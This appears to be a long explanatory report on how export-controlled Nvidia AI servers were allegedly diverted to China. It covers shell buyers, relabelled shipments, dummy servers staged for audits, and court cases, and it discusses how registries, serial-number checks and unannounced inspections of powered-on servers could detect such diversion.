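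Gigabyte also said it could not yet confirm that the rack was in Shanghai. AFP's report in Deccan Chronicle, *Taiwan's Gigabyte Probes Reports About Nvidia Server Found in China* (2026), likewise says the company was still investigating whether this was the rack it had shipped. The successful match only linked a number in a loan filing to a number in a shipping record. A borrower could in theory copy a serial number from a photograph and pledge a rack it doesn't have. This is unlikely here, since a bank lending $14 million has good reason to inspect its collateral, but no warranty database can rule it out. The rack's number also doesn't show whether the original 72 GPUs are still inside. Someone would have to open the trays and compare the modules with Gigabyte's assembly records.

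Gigabyte can ask the first buyer what happened next, but it has limited means of getting an answer. It requires customers to give written assurances against diversion, and it said it would stop shipments if this buyer had broken their agreement. AsiaOne reports that the company believed it had sent the same customer further small shipments after the rack. Neither US officials nor Taiwanese investigators had contacted Gigabyte by 30 November. According to Voltgrid News, the company also plans to check its customers' origins and shareholders under a new vetting system.

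### Four hundred servers in the loan files

The New York Times used the same method on a larger scale. Its reporters went through hundreds of pages of filings to China's central bank, in which companies listed servers as collateral for loans. The filings give serial numbers for "AI high-performance servers" or "modules" without mentioning Nvidia, and the reporters compared these numbers with records on the Supermicro and Gigabyte websites. According to the article, which The Straits Times carried as *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang* (2026), they identified nearly 400 servers at companies in Inner Mongolia, Shanghai and Anhui connected to Huang and her family. Most contained H100s or H200s, and 28 had Blackwell chips.

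Supermicro responded that it did not do business with those companies. This may well be true if the servers reached them through resellers. A website lookup can't confirm this or rule it out, because it gives the model but not the chain of buyers.

The serial number alone also cannot show whether a server is in China unlawfully. President Trump decided in December 2025 to allow sales of the H200 to China, so an H200 server there today might be a legal import. The Times could point out that many of the filings were older than that decision. For servers that first appear in later filings, an investigator would need the shipment date and any licence covering the shipment.

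Most H100 and H200 servers hold eight GPUs, so 400 of them would contain roughly 3,000 chips. That is less than 1 percent of Epoch AI's median estimate of the chips diverted to China through 2025. The reporters could find these servers because their holders had borrowed against them and the lenders' filings included serial numbers. A company that paid cash would not appear in such filings. The method also depends on server makers keeping their lookup pages public, and on borrowers still giving accurate serial numbers now that reporters have shown they can be used to trace servers.

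### A registry with random inspections

*Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a CNAS working paper by Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald, proposed tracing chips forward with a chip registry and random inspections. The registry would record who holds each chip and where it is meant to be.

In a registry of this kind, the exporter enters the serial numbers at the first sale. Anyone who resells a chip must report the new owner and address. Inspectors pick serial numbers at random from the database, go to the listed addresses and ask to see those chips.

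Inspectors can keep costs down by checking a random sample of servers. If a fraction *p* of the registered servers is missing and inspectors check *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one missing server is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 5 percent missing, 60 checks give a 95 percent chance, whether the registry covers ten thousand servers or a million. With 0.5 percent missing, the same chance requires about 600 checks. A small team could therefore detect large-scale diversion, though it might miss a smuggler who takes only a few servers out of a large number.

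The formula assumes that an inspector can tell when the holder presents something else in place of a missing server. Labels are weak evidence of a server's identity, and prosecutors in the Supermicro case allege that people swapped stickers between machines. An inspector who switches on the server and reads its modules' serial numbers is harder to fool. A registry could also identify chips by their cryptographic keys instead of their serial numbers, so that copying a number would no longer be enough to pass off one chip as another.

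Even a registry based on serial numbers would have helped with the Shanghai rack. If the Malaysian customer had reported a resale, investigators would have known the next buyer. If it had reported nothing, the registry would still have listed the rack in Malaysia, and the loan filing would have contradicted that entry. Failing to report would itself be a violation. But the reporting duty would fall mainly on foreign companies, including shells that may have closed by the time investigators look for them.

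BIS has not announced a registry, but its November 2026 rule did adopt another of the paper's recommendations, a licence requirement for AI chips going to key third countries. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would allow the Commerce Department to keep a record of each covered chip's location and current end user. Nvidia may start tracking chips first. The Straits Times reports that the company said on 30 November it would begin requiring overseas buyers to use software that tracks where its chips are. Those records would presumably belong to Nvidia, which has a commercial interest in its customers' good standing.

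### How prescription medicines compare

The United States already traces most prescription medicines package by package. The Drug Supply Chain Security Act of 2013 requires manufacturers to mark each package with a code for the drug, a serial number, a lot number and an expiry date, and to put the same details in a two-dimensional bar code. At each sale on the way to the pharmacy, the seller gives the buyer an electronic record of the transaction, and companies must keep these records for at least six years.

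There is no central database, so when the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) investigates a suspect package, it asks the companies in the chain for their records. Manufacturers and wholesalers generally have one business day to answer. The system took more than a decade to build. The FDA set deadlines in 2025 for larger companies to trace individual packages electronically and exempted small pharmacies until November 2026.

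Some companies buy medicines in large containers and repackage them in smaller ones. The law requires these companies to put a new identifier on each new package and keep a record linking it to the manufacturer's original identifier. A company that takes a GB300 rack apart and sells the trays has no comparable duty.

The law lets companies trade only with authorised partners, which generally means companies that a state has licensed or that have registered with the FDA. Under such a law, Rimba Compute, the fictional reseller in Kuala Lumpur, would have needed a licence to enter the business and could have lost it for keeping bad records. In most countries, chip resellers need only an ordinary company registration.

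The drug-tracing system depends, though, on the requirement that buyers refuse packages without a transaction record. A wholesaler that sells without records has trouble finding a lawful pharmacy to take the goods, so a gap in the records tends to be noticed at the next sale. The law works well for keeping counterfeit or stolen medicines out of American pharmacies, where everyone in the chain is under American law. Chip controls have the opposite aim of keeping genuine goods from leaving the lawful market. The final buyer in Shenzhen is outside US jurisdiction and has no reason to refuse a server without a history, and the missing history, if anything, protects the people who supplied it.

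The medicines law also stops at the pharmacy and doesn't trace packages to patients. That is enough because patients normally use up the medicine and don't resell it. A server can run for years and be resold long after its first owner has finished with it, so a similar law for chips would have to require reports for as long as the hardware was worth smuggling.

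## How did shell buyers and relabelled shipments get past the checks?

Serial numbers become useful once someone has found a server, but end-user statements and export filings have to work earlier, at the sale or at the port. Since August 2025, prosecutors in the United States, Taiwan and Singapore have brought at least seven cases against people who allegedly got past these earlier checks or tried to. The table omits the Supermicro case, which depends on what inspectors later saw.

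| Case | Hardware and value | Alleged route | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions, California | H100s and other chips worth tens of millions of dollars | Through Malaysia to China | Two people charged, August 2025 |
| Hao Global, Texas, and a New Jersey warehouse | Over 7,000 H100s and H200s for about $160 million, some never delivered | Through Singapore to Hong Kong, later through Canada | Owner and company pleaded guilty, October 2025; two other men pleaded not guilty, and the judge delayed the trial in June 2026 |
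| Janford Realtor, Florida | 400 A100s exported; 50 H200s and ten supercomputers with H100s stopped; $3.89 million in payments from China | Through Malaysia and Thailand to China | Four people indicted, November 2025 |
| Zheng, Kelly and English | 1,250 servers ordered, the first 750 for about $170 million; neither sale completed | Through Thailand to China | Three people charged, March 2026 |
| Flying Tiger Tech, Taiwan | 130 servers with B300s, of which 74 allegedly reached China | From Taiwan to China | Nine people indicted, August 2026 |
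| Earthmade Computer, California | Servers worth over $300 million | Through Kuala Lumpur to China | Owner indicted and arrested, October 2026 |
| Singapore purchases | 917 servers that may contain Nvidia chips | The reported charge concerns the purchases | One executive charged, reported November 2026 |

Alan Hao Hsu, the owner of Hao Global, and the company itself have admitted guilt. Most of the other accounts are still allegations.

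The cases differ in where the record first stopped matching the goods. Some buyers gave the seller a false end user. Others named a false destination in otherwise accurate papers, or described the goods as something else. In every completed diversion, the goods were also finally moved into China, a step the original papers did not show.

### A false end user

Hsu had to falsify very little for his first purchase. In October 2024 his shell company, Hao Global, bought 60 H100 baseboards from the computer maker Lenovo for $10.8 million. A baseboard is a circuit board that connects up to eight GPUs, so the price came to roughly $22,500 per chip. The Wire China, a magazine about Chinese business, found in court documents that Hsu had told Lenovo's compliance staff the chips were for an end user in the United States. The real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. An invoice for this sale could have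 listed the correct goods, price and purchaser without naming the Shenzhen company.

The buyer and the supposed user were both American, so Lenovo was making a domestic sale. It needed no export licence and had no reason to make an export filing that an official might have looked at. Lenovo told the magazine that this was a standard domestic sale to a customer who had falsified its identity, paperwork and compliance assurances.

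Hao Global's bank statements would have shown more. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, Hsu and his company received more than $50 million in wire transfers that originated in China. The Wire China traced one of the smaller payments, $1.5 million that a Hong Kong logistics company called Fortune Global wired to Hao Global on 15 January 2025. Two days later Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit on a $55.6 million order for 300 baseboards holding 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s. Lenovo would have seen only the payment from its own customer unless it had asked where the money came from.

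In the Tampa case, a supplier was allegedly part of the scheme. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) describes Janford Realtor as a front that bought GPUs and never took part in a real estate transaction. An honest seller would have wondered why a realtor wanted AI chips. But Brian Raymond, whose Alabama electronics company supplied GPUs to the group, is one of the four defendants. If the allegation is true, his company had no incentive to check the end user. A seller further up the supply chain might have checked, but its customer would have been an electronics company, which is a much more plausible buyer of GPUs.

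Prosecutors say the group also drew up fake contracts and lied about where the GPUs were going. It allegedly got 400 A100s to China in two exports between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two more exports, but the department has not explained what led agents to the group.

Supermicro's Taiwanese subsidiary sells B300 servers only to approved buyers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs*, which draws on a DIGITIMES report about the indictment. Each buyer must promise not to pass the servers to customers in China or to others under sanctions, and an order of eight or more triggers an on-site inspection by staff from both companies. Flying Tiger Tech, a Taiwanese server trader, obtained approval and ordered 130 servers, declaring that it was the end user and would install them in Taiwan. Ordering through a distributor,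 Albatron Technology, limited what Supermicro examined.

Prosecutors in the port city of Keelung allege that 74 of the 130 servers entered China, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). At eight GPUs per server, that would be 592 chips. Flying Tiger's approved status could show only that it was a known company that had signed the right agreement. The best chance of stopping the sale seems to have been to ask why a firm that trades in servers needed more than a thousand of the newest AI chips for its own use.

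Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that Singapore's charge against an executive, a Chinese national, also concerns questionable purchases, in this case of 917 servers that may contain Nvidia accelerators. The headline describes the servers as smuggled, but the article's account of the charge does not go that far. If each server held eight GPUs, the total would be more than 7,300 chips, slightly more than Hsu agreed to buy. Investigators would need to know the chip model to determine which export controls applied.

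### A sale that the checks stopped

Sellers sometimes catch a false end user. In October 2023 Tommy Shad English, of Atlanta, ordered 750 servers for about $170 million from a California hardware company, claiming to act for a company in Thailand. Of these, 600 contained export-controlled chips. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*, English certified that the servers were not going to China. In January 2024 he sent the seller more than $20 million as partial payment.

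The same month, in emails about a coming compliance review, English asked the seller to copy in his two alleged partners, Stanley Yi Zheng and Matthew Kelly. The seller noticed that Zheng's company was in China and said it was odd that nobody from the Thai company was on the list. In February the chipmaker did its own review and could not verify the end user in Thailand, and the sale fell through.

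The seller discovered the scheme only because English failed to keep his partners out of the emails. The chip maker's check could have worked without that mistake, but it would be less effective against a front as well prepared as the fictional Rimba Compute was after its first year. Small, honest companies can also be hard to verify from abroad, so a seller that turned away every buyer it couldn't verify would lose some lawful business.

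In April 2024 English tried to order another 500 servers from the same seller, this time on behalf of a second Thai company, and signed a certificate naming that company as the end user. This sale also failed, although the department does not say why. Prosecutors charged the three men in March 2026, more than two years after the first sale began to fail.

The certificates are evidence of what English told the seller, and text messages help show what he knew. In June 2023 Kelly wrote that someone needed more details about English's company, its customers and its revenue. English replied that he had faked those details weeks earlier. In March 2024 Kelly drafted a message to potential partners that mentioned customers in China, and Zheng told him to remove every reference to China because it would attract the US government's attention. Zheng also assured him that nobody could use their conversation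 as evidence.

### Accurate papers for a false destination

EconoTimes reports that in one Los Angeles case the shipments were labelled for Malaysia or Singapore, and their paperwork appeared valid when they left the United States. According to prosecutors, exports to those countries did not need a licence at the time. EconoTimes does not name the defendants, and two prosecutions in the Los Angeles area broadly fit its description.

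The older case concerns ALX Solutions of El Monte. GMA Network's *Two Chinese nationals in California accused of illegally shipping Nvidia AI chips* reports that Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang allegedly exported H100s and other technology to China without licences from October 2022 to July 2025. The company was founded in 2022, shortly after the chip controls began. Investigators searched its office and seized the defendants' phones. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested*, the phones held messages about sending controlled chips through Malaysia to evade US export law.

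The other is the case against Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer. The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced his arrest on 1 October 2026, on a three-count indictment. According to Faisal (2026), in *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China*, an article on a small technology news site, the alleged route ran from Los Angeles through Kuala Lumpur, with $176 million in wire payments. English's first order cost about $227,000 per server. At that price, $300 million would buy about 1,300 servers, or fewer if Lui's were newer and more expensive.

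Opening the crates does little to stop this method, because a customs officer in Los Angeles would find exactly the servers listed on the declaration. The shipment stops matching its papers only when the servers leave Malaysia.

A courier or forwarder may still have a record of the onward journey. On Hsu's first purchase, a single courier collected the chips from Lenovo's distribution center in North Carolina, took them to New York, and flew them to Singapore and then Hong Kong. One company's files could therefore cover the whole trip, and investigators used shipping records to follow Hsu's purchases through Singapore and Malaysia. A more careful smuggler could hire one forwarder to deliver to a warehouse in Singapore and another to collect from it, so that neither would have a record of the full route.

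Under the November 2026 licence rule, an exporter using the same method usually has to deceive BIS as well as the seller. The exporter can instead ship the chips labelled as a product that needs no licence.

### Chips disguised as adapters

Hsu's group was already using false descriptions in early 2025. For the order Fortune Global was funding, Hsu told Lenovo that the end user was an AI company in Thailand. In February he tried to export the first 32 baseboards through Atlanta, but BIS agents detained them. According to The Wire China, he then began using a network of warehouses around New York.

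The best account of the relabelling is a BIS special agent's sworn statement in *Criminal Complaint* (O'Neill, 2025), which supports the charges against Fanyue Gong, who owns a Brooklyn technology company. The case is in a Houston court, but agents watched the work at a warehouse in Secaucus, New Jersey.

A Chinese logistics company sent the warehouse operator delivery orders that listed the number, weight and dimensions of the pallets but, unusually, not their contents. It also arranged for "engineers" to come and test the goods. Gong allegedly hired these men to change the labels. He organised them through a group chat whose Chinese name meant "stick labels in warehouses".

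Someone in the chat asked for measurements so that one label would cover the bar code and another would cover the Nvidia trademark. The replacement labels bore the name SANDKYAN, apparently an invented brand. On 29 April 2025 Gong announced a job of 60 units, which O'Neill takes to be baseboards, and that evening another member reported that all 60 were finished. Hsu had paid Lenovo $10.8 million for the same number six months earlier.

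Agents who returned to the warehouse on 13 May found that someone had taped over the anti-tampering tape on the boxes. New outer labels described the contents as an "Adapter Group" made in Taiwan and had new product numbers, serial numbers and QR codes. A label that the group had discussed five days earlier read "made in China". The workers evidently only needed the boxes to look ordinary until the goods had left the country, and were not trying to invent a consistent history for them.

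Trucks then took the goods to a shipping company in New York. From 12 March 2025 until at least 13 May, the company filed export declarations for adapters and stated that no licence was required. It left the export control number blank and listed an air freight facility near Toronto's international airport as the destination.

The labels made these declarations harder to challenge. An officer who compared the declaration with the outside of the box would have seen adapters listed on both. Inside the box, the officer would have found a SANDKYAN label where the Nvidia one had been. Someone who knew what an Nvidia baseboard looks like, or who installed the board in a working server and read the chips' identifiers, would probably not have been fooled. But export officers see too many circuit boards to test them all.

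According to *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), the statement of another BIS agent, Benlin Yuan ran a data center services company in Virginia that stored a separate batch of GPUs for the Hong Kong logistics firm. An associate told one of Yuan's employees to replace the Nvidia labels with false ones. Yuan told the employee not to put on the false labels because they looked suspicious, so the employee only removed the originals.

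The paperwork also conflicted. A March bill of lading for three pallets of adapters listed the Hong Kong logistics company as the ultimate consignee, while the export declarations gave Toronto as the destination. The declarations listed a Colorado company as the exporter, but its address was a co-working space where nobody had heard of the company. In the New Jersey warehouse, agents found an invoice for 100 H200s on one pallet, which listed an Australian buyer and Australia as the final destination.

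Few people could compare these papers, because the government had the export declarations, the shipping company had the bill of lading, and the invoice was on a pallet. Officials could have spotted the blank control numbers without any other document, and O'Neill calls leaving that field empty a tactic for concealing what a shipment is. A computer could flag every such filing, but if honest exporters often leave the field blank too, officers would have to check many harmless shipments.

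### How agents stopped the New Jersey shipments

On 10 May 2025 agents received a tip that pallets of Nvidia GPUs bound for China were in the New Jersey warehouse. The Wire China could not identify the source of the tip. A representative of the warehouse operator gave agents photographs of the goods and copies of delivery orders, and told them that more pallets were on the way. Two days later an undercover agent chatted in Mandarin with a worker, who said he was changing the labels for "export purposes" and that they had better not discuss it further. BIS removed goods worth more than $30 million.

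The owners thought someone had stolen the chips. A man connected with Fortune Global offered the undercover agent $1 million for their return if a team could inspect them first. Yuan allegedly helped assemble the team. Its members opened the SANDKYAN boxes in view of surveillance cameras and compared the contents with photographs of the original Nvidia labels. They were satisfied, and an associate sent the money to a government-controlled account.

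When BIS sent a formal detention notice, Yuan and others allegedly made up a story about the customer to get the chips back. If this is true, investigators should be wary of explanations a company writes after a seizure, even detailed ones. Records from before the seizure are better evidence because their authors did not yet know which facts they would have to explain.

The relabelling operation may have had several suppliers. Two bills of lading in the warehouse listed a Massachusetts retailer of Nvidia GPUs as the seller, and The Wire China notes that the court documents point to participants prosecutors have not charged. A retailer can ship goods to a warehouse in New Jersey without knowing what will happen to them there, so the bills alone do not implicate it.

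### The Houston trial and the excluded evidence

Prosecutors announced the Houston case on the same day in December 2025 that President Trump opened H200 sales to China. The change did not make the earlier exports lawful, but Yuan's and Gong's lawyers could try to use it in their defence. In early June 2026 the judge ordered prosecutors to give the defence unpublished White House material about the new policy, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026). The judge had indicated that he would otherwise have grounds to dismiss the case. Prosecutors argued that the material was privileged.

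On 15 June the judge reversed himself and delayed the trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026). Both orders concerned what prosecutors must show the defence, and neither excluded evidence from the trial.

A court excluded key evidence in one of the five American prosecutions that EconoTimes reviewed, which include the Supermicro case. EconoTimes does not identify the case or the evidence. Such a ruling could matter a great deal. If a court threw out the messages from the phones at ALX Solutions, for example, prosecutors would still have the export records, but those might show only that the company sent goods to Malaysia, which could be lawful. Prosecutors would need other evidence that the defendants knew the chips were going on to China.

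### How typical are the known cases?

In Houston, a tip led agents to the warehouse. Private messages are important evidence in the Zheng and ALX Solutions cases, and investigators followed payments in the Tampa, Houston and Earthmade cases. Export papers helped mostly after agents had a suspect. For example, the descriptions on the New Jersey labels led O'Neill to export declarations that had been accumulating for two months. The Atlanta detention may be an exception. The Wire China does not say what prompted it, and it might have been routine screening of export filings.

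Smugglers are easier to catch when other people witness their work. Gong's group chat had 20 to 30 members, and the work took place in rented warehouses in the United States, where BIS could send an undercover agent. American investigators would have a much harder time finding three people who buy servers in Kuala Lumpur and discuss their plans only in person.

The publicly known cases can give a very misleading picture of which methods are most common, because investigators may catch some methods more often than others. Suppose 80 smuggling schemes send correctly described servers to Malaysia and investigators catch 5 percent of them, while another 20 disguise goods in American warehouses and investigators catch 40 percent. The public would then learn of four schemes of the first type and eight of the second. Disguised goods would account for two thirds of the known cases but only a fifth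 of all schemes. Nobody knows the true rates, so the seven cases show that each method exists but not which is most common.

Lennart Heim, an independent AI policy analyst, told The Wire China that the Houston group stood out because it worked inside the United States, where law enforcement is much more active, and he wondered how many similar schemes there were. Hsu's 7,000 chips, including those he never received, equal about 1.5 percent of Epoch AI's median estimate of the chips diverted to China through 2025. Heim thinks schemes of this size are unlikely to supply the huge clusters that train the most advanced AI models, but could supply research institutes or military users. Nvidia says China has more than enough domestic chips for its military.

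The dollar figures are also hard to add up. Faisal's headline total of $974 million combines the payments the Janford group received, everything Hsu's group exported or tried to export, the servers in the Supermicro case that allegedly reached China, and the servers Lui allegedly smuggled. Because the total includes unproven claims and chips that agents seized before they left the country, it doesn't measure what arrived in China.

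CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (December 2026) reported allegations that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and his deputies had obstructed investigations. One source said that cases had "died inside Commerce" and that the department's own investigators had turned to the FBI. If that is right, the public record also omits some schemes that investigators had already found.

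## What happened when auditors and inspectors went to count the servers?

A seller or government that doubts the papers can send someone to look at the servers. In August 2025, auditors from Supermicro visited a large customer in Southeast Asia and recorded 2,107 units in three warehouses. Federal prosecutors in New York allege that the real servers were already in China and that the customer had filled its warehouses with replicas. In June 2025, US agents had visited Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company. Nobody has yet shown publicly whether all of Megaspeed's chips are where they should be.

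### The customer called Company-1

The Supermicro indictment, which a Manhattan court unsealed on 19 March 2026, charges three men. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded Supermicro in 1993 and was a senior vice president and board member. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The customer appears only as Company-1.

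The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes how the servers allegedly reached China. Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers there, and told executives at Company-1 what to order. Company-1 placed the orders as if the servers were for its own use. Supermicro assembled many of them in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1 elsewhere in the region. A logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Neither Supermicro nor the defendants had a licence to export them there.

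Company-1 was a major Supermicro customer, not a three-month-old shell with a virtual office. Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers to China*, reports that it ranked 11th among the company's customers in fiscal 2024, with $99.7 million in revenue. It bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers over 2024 and 2025.

Supermicro's compliance staff noticed the growth, put holds on shipments, and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), an online summary of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly took steps to remove the holds. Chang also allegedly helped produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data center space for everything it was buying. An attestation from the data center operator, which BIS recommends, would have been harder to fake.

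In the Houston case, Hsu lied to Lenovo from outside the company, but here two of the alleged organisers worked for the seller, and one sat on its board. When compliance staff ask a sales executive about a doubtful customer, they normally assume he isn't involved in the deception.

In January 2025, according to messages quoted by prosecutors, Liaw texted an executive at Company-1 that they had to speed up shipments before 13 May, when he expected new export restrictions to begin. Between late April and mid-May, at least $510 million worth of American-assembled servers allegedly went to China. At the roughly $227,000 per server that English agreed to pay in 2023, that would be about 2,200 servers, or fewer if they were newer models.

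In March 2025 the Company-1 executive sent Liaw a news article about people accused of smuggling Nvidia chips to China and wrote that he was very concerned. Liaw tried to reassure him and kept asking about orders.

Supermicro had dealt with a pass-through buyer before. In 2006 it pleaded guilty to illegally exporting computer equipment to Iran, after a distributor in Dubai passed on servers and parts in six shipments between 2001 and 2003. The company paid about $455,000 in fines and settlements and set up an export control programme. None of its founders faced charges.

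### Two audits and a government inspection

Supermicro's compliance team began its first audit of Company-1 in late 2024. According to the indictment, Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor, also a Supermicro employee, to carry it out.

The company planned a stricter audit for August 2025, and Sun and Chang allegedly prepared for it by filling Company-1's warehouses with nonworking replicas of Supermicro servers. Sun said the job would need about 100 people, forklift operators, meals and a 20-seat shuttle bus between the hotel and the warehouse. During the audit, prosecutors say, Supermicro's compliance worker was elsewhere, enjoying entertainment paid for by Company-1. Sun told Liaw that the audit had gone smoothly and covered 2,107 units. "That's spectacular!" Liaw replied, and he placed new orders within days.

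The number of dummies is uncertain. The Department of Justice refers to thousands over the whole scheme, while Gerut puts the number for the August audit in the hundreds. If Gerut's figure is right, most of the 2,107 units must have been something else, perhaps real servers or boxes that nobody opened.

The $2.5 billion total should also have prompted questions, because it would buy about 11,000 servers at English's price and 5,500 even at twice that price. The audit may have covered only some of the purchases, or Company-1 may have claimed that the rest were running in data centers.

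It was also odd for a company to keep so many AI servers in storage. If each unit had eight GPUs, nearly 17,000 chips were sitting idle. Renting them out at $2 per chip per hour would have brought in about $800,000 a day. Running them would have taken roughly 20 to 30 megawatts before cooling, so an auditor could have asked which utility would supply the power. A real customer might have had an innocent reason for the delay, such as an unfinished building, but it could have shown the auditor the site.

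In December 2025 BIS sent an officer to carry out a post-shipment verification, a visit to confirm that exported goods are where the exporter said they would be. Prosecutors say that Sun and another broker prepared by unpacking some of the August dummies. They used a hair dryer to remove labels and serial number stickers, which they put on the dummies and their boxes, presumably so that the numbers would match the shipments under inspection. Then they repacked the dummies in Supermicro boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded the work. When the officer came, Sun allegedly introduced himself as "Michael" from Company-1's law firm and answered questions.

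It isn't clear whether the officer believed him. Prosecutors describe the staging as an attempt to pass the inspection, and brought charges about three months later. BIS may have been suspicious already, or investigators may have obtained the camera footage only afterwards. Supermicro's chief executive, Charles Liang, wrote that the scheme had deceived both federal authorities and the company's compliance team.

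### What Sun admitted, and what Liaw denies

Sun, who had pleaded not guilty, changed his plea to guilty on 8 October 2026. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) lists four counts: conspiracy to violate export controls, to smuggle goods, to defraud the United States and to obstruct justice. The March indictment had charged each man with only the first three.

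By pleading guilty, Sun admitted to taking part in a conspiracy to divert servers, but his plea doesn't confirm every detail of the indictment. News reports of the plea repeat the indictment's account of the dummies and the hair dryer but don't quote Sun describing them in court. His plea also doesn't prove the case against the other defendants.

He could still testify against them. He pleaded guilty under a deal with prosecutors, who have not disclosed whether he agreed to cooperate, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. His sentencing is scheduled for 8 September 2027, about six months after Liaw's trial is due to begin.

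Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is free on a $5 million bond. His trial was due to start on 2 November 2026. At a hearing in June, his lawyer disclosed that Supermicro had received a grand jury subpoena and argued that the company's response might produce documents useful to the defence. The judge moved the trial to March 2027 (Rubenfeld, 2026, *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*). Chang has not appeared in court, according to *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026).

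Supermicro is not a defendant. In a letter to stakeholders in March, Supermicro (2026) described itself as a victim of the three men. Its independent directors finished their own investigation in August and found no evidence that current senior managers had known about the alleged scheme, or that the company had sold controlled products to banned companies or individuals. The first finding does not cover Liaw, who is no longer a senior manager. The second does not rule out such sales to Company-1, which may not have been on any list of banned customers.

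Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*, reports that an earlier board investigation in 2024 examined 11 export transactions and found no sign that anyone had tried to get around export controls. Prosecutors say the scheme was already running at the time. After the 2026 investigation, Supermicro dismissed some employees in sales, technical support and business development for breaking company policies. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock market regulator, has also asked the company for documents about the customer in the indictment.

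### How many servers should an inspector check?

Suppose a customer should have 2,000 servers in a warehouse and 10 percent of them are missing. If an inspector picks 22 serial numbers at random from the seller's records and asks to see those machines, the chance that all 22 are there is 0.9²², or about 10 percent.

Now suppose the customer has replaced the missing servers with dummies, and that an inspector recognises a dummy only one time in ten. Each check has a 10 percent chance of falling on a dummy and, if it does, a 10 percent chance that the inspector recognises it, so the chance of exposing the fraud is 1 percent per check. The chance that all 22 checks find nothing is 0.99²², or about 80 percent.

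| What the inspector does | Chance of recognising a dummy | Servers checked | Chance of finding nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks for empty spaces, no dummies present | Not needed | 22 | 10% |
| Looks at each machine | 10% | 22 | 80% |
| Looks at ten times as many machines | 10% | 220 | 11% |
| Switches each machine on | 95% | 22 | 11% |

All four rows assume that 10 percent of the servers are missing. The last two give the same result, but the inspector in the last row visits a tenth as many machines. Switching servers on is probably a better use of an inspector's day than just looking at them, even if it takes several times as long per server.

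The third row is also too optimistic, because it assumes that each look at a dummy is an independent chance to recognise it. An inspector who can't tell one good replica from a real server will probably be fooled by the next one too. Suppose that one inspector in ten can recognise every dummy and the other nine recognise none. The chance of finding nothing is then 91 percent with 22 checks and still 90 percent with 220, because nine inspectors in ten would fail however many machines they looked at. A more experienced inspector or a better test would help.

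Auditors can learn very little from a complete count. Supermicro's auditors recorded 2,107 units, far more than any sampling plan would require. But if they just compared labels with a list, they tested only whether Company-1 had the right labels.

### Why inspectors should switch servers on and arrive unannounced

An inspector can expose a replica that doesn't work by plugging it in. A real server's management controller would report a serial number and a list of parts, but a careful forger could imitate this with a cheap circuit board inside the dummy. The inspector should therefore start the whole server from her own drive. She can then compare the GPUs' serial numbers with the factory's assembly records, and run a large calculation that eight real GPUs would finish in seconds and ordinary processors would not. Each chip's response to a cryptographic challenge would be even harder to fake.

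Servers are hard to power up in a warehouse because an eight-GPU machine may need more power than the building's sockets can deliver. Inspectors might have to take a few to a nearby data center, and each weighs well over 100 kilograms. A simpler way to catch a crude dummy is to weigh the box, or to open it and remove the server's lid. A smuggler can respond by adding weight or fitting scrap parts, but making thousands of good replicas would be expensive.

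An owner can also beat a test of working servers if they know when it will happen. A company that has kept 300 real servers could move them to whichever warehouse the inspectors plan to visit and change the labels overnight. The August staging allegedly required 100 people and a shuttle bus, too much to arrange in an hour. Inspectors can prevent this by arriving unannounced at all three warehouses at the same time.

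An inspector needs to arrive unannounced and also switch the servers on. A surprise visit makes it hard to borrow real servers, and switching the machines on exposes the fakes. Prosecutors say that some of the August dummies were brought out again in December, so Company-1's warehouses may have held replicas for months, in which case an unannounced visitor who only counted boxes would have counted fakes as servers.

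It is also hard to keep a visit secret. BIS usually needs the host government's consent. A seller's contracts can give it the right to visit at short notice, but its local office will probably know the customer best and expect to arrange the visit. At Supermicro that would have meant telling Chang, who allegedly worked with Company-1's executives to control what auditors could see. The auditors should report to someone outside sales, choose which serial numbers to check themselves, and not tell the local office which day they are coming.

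### Megaspeed and the unopened boxes

Prosecutors in the Supermicro case have a guilty plea and camera footage, but the Megaspeed case is still unresolved. Megaspeed has acquired $4.6 billion to $4.8 billion of Nvidia hardware since 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026).

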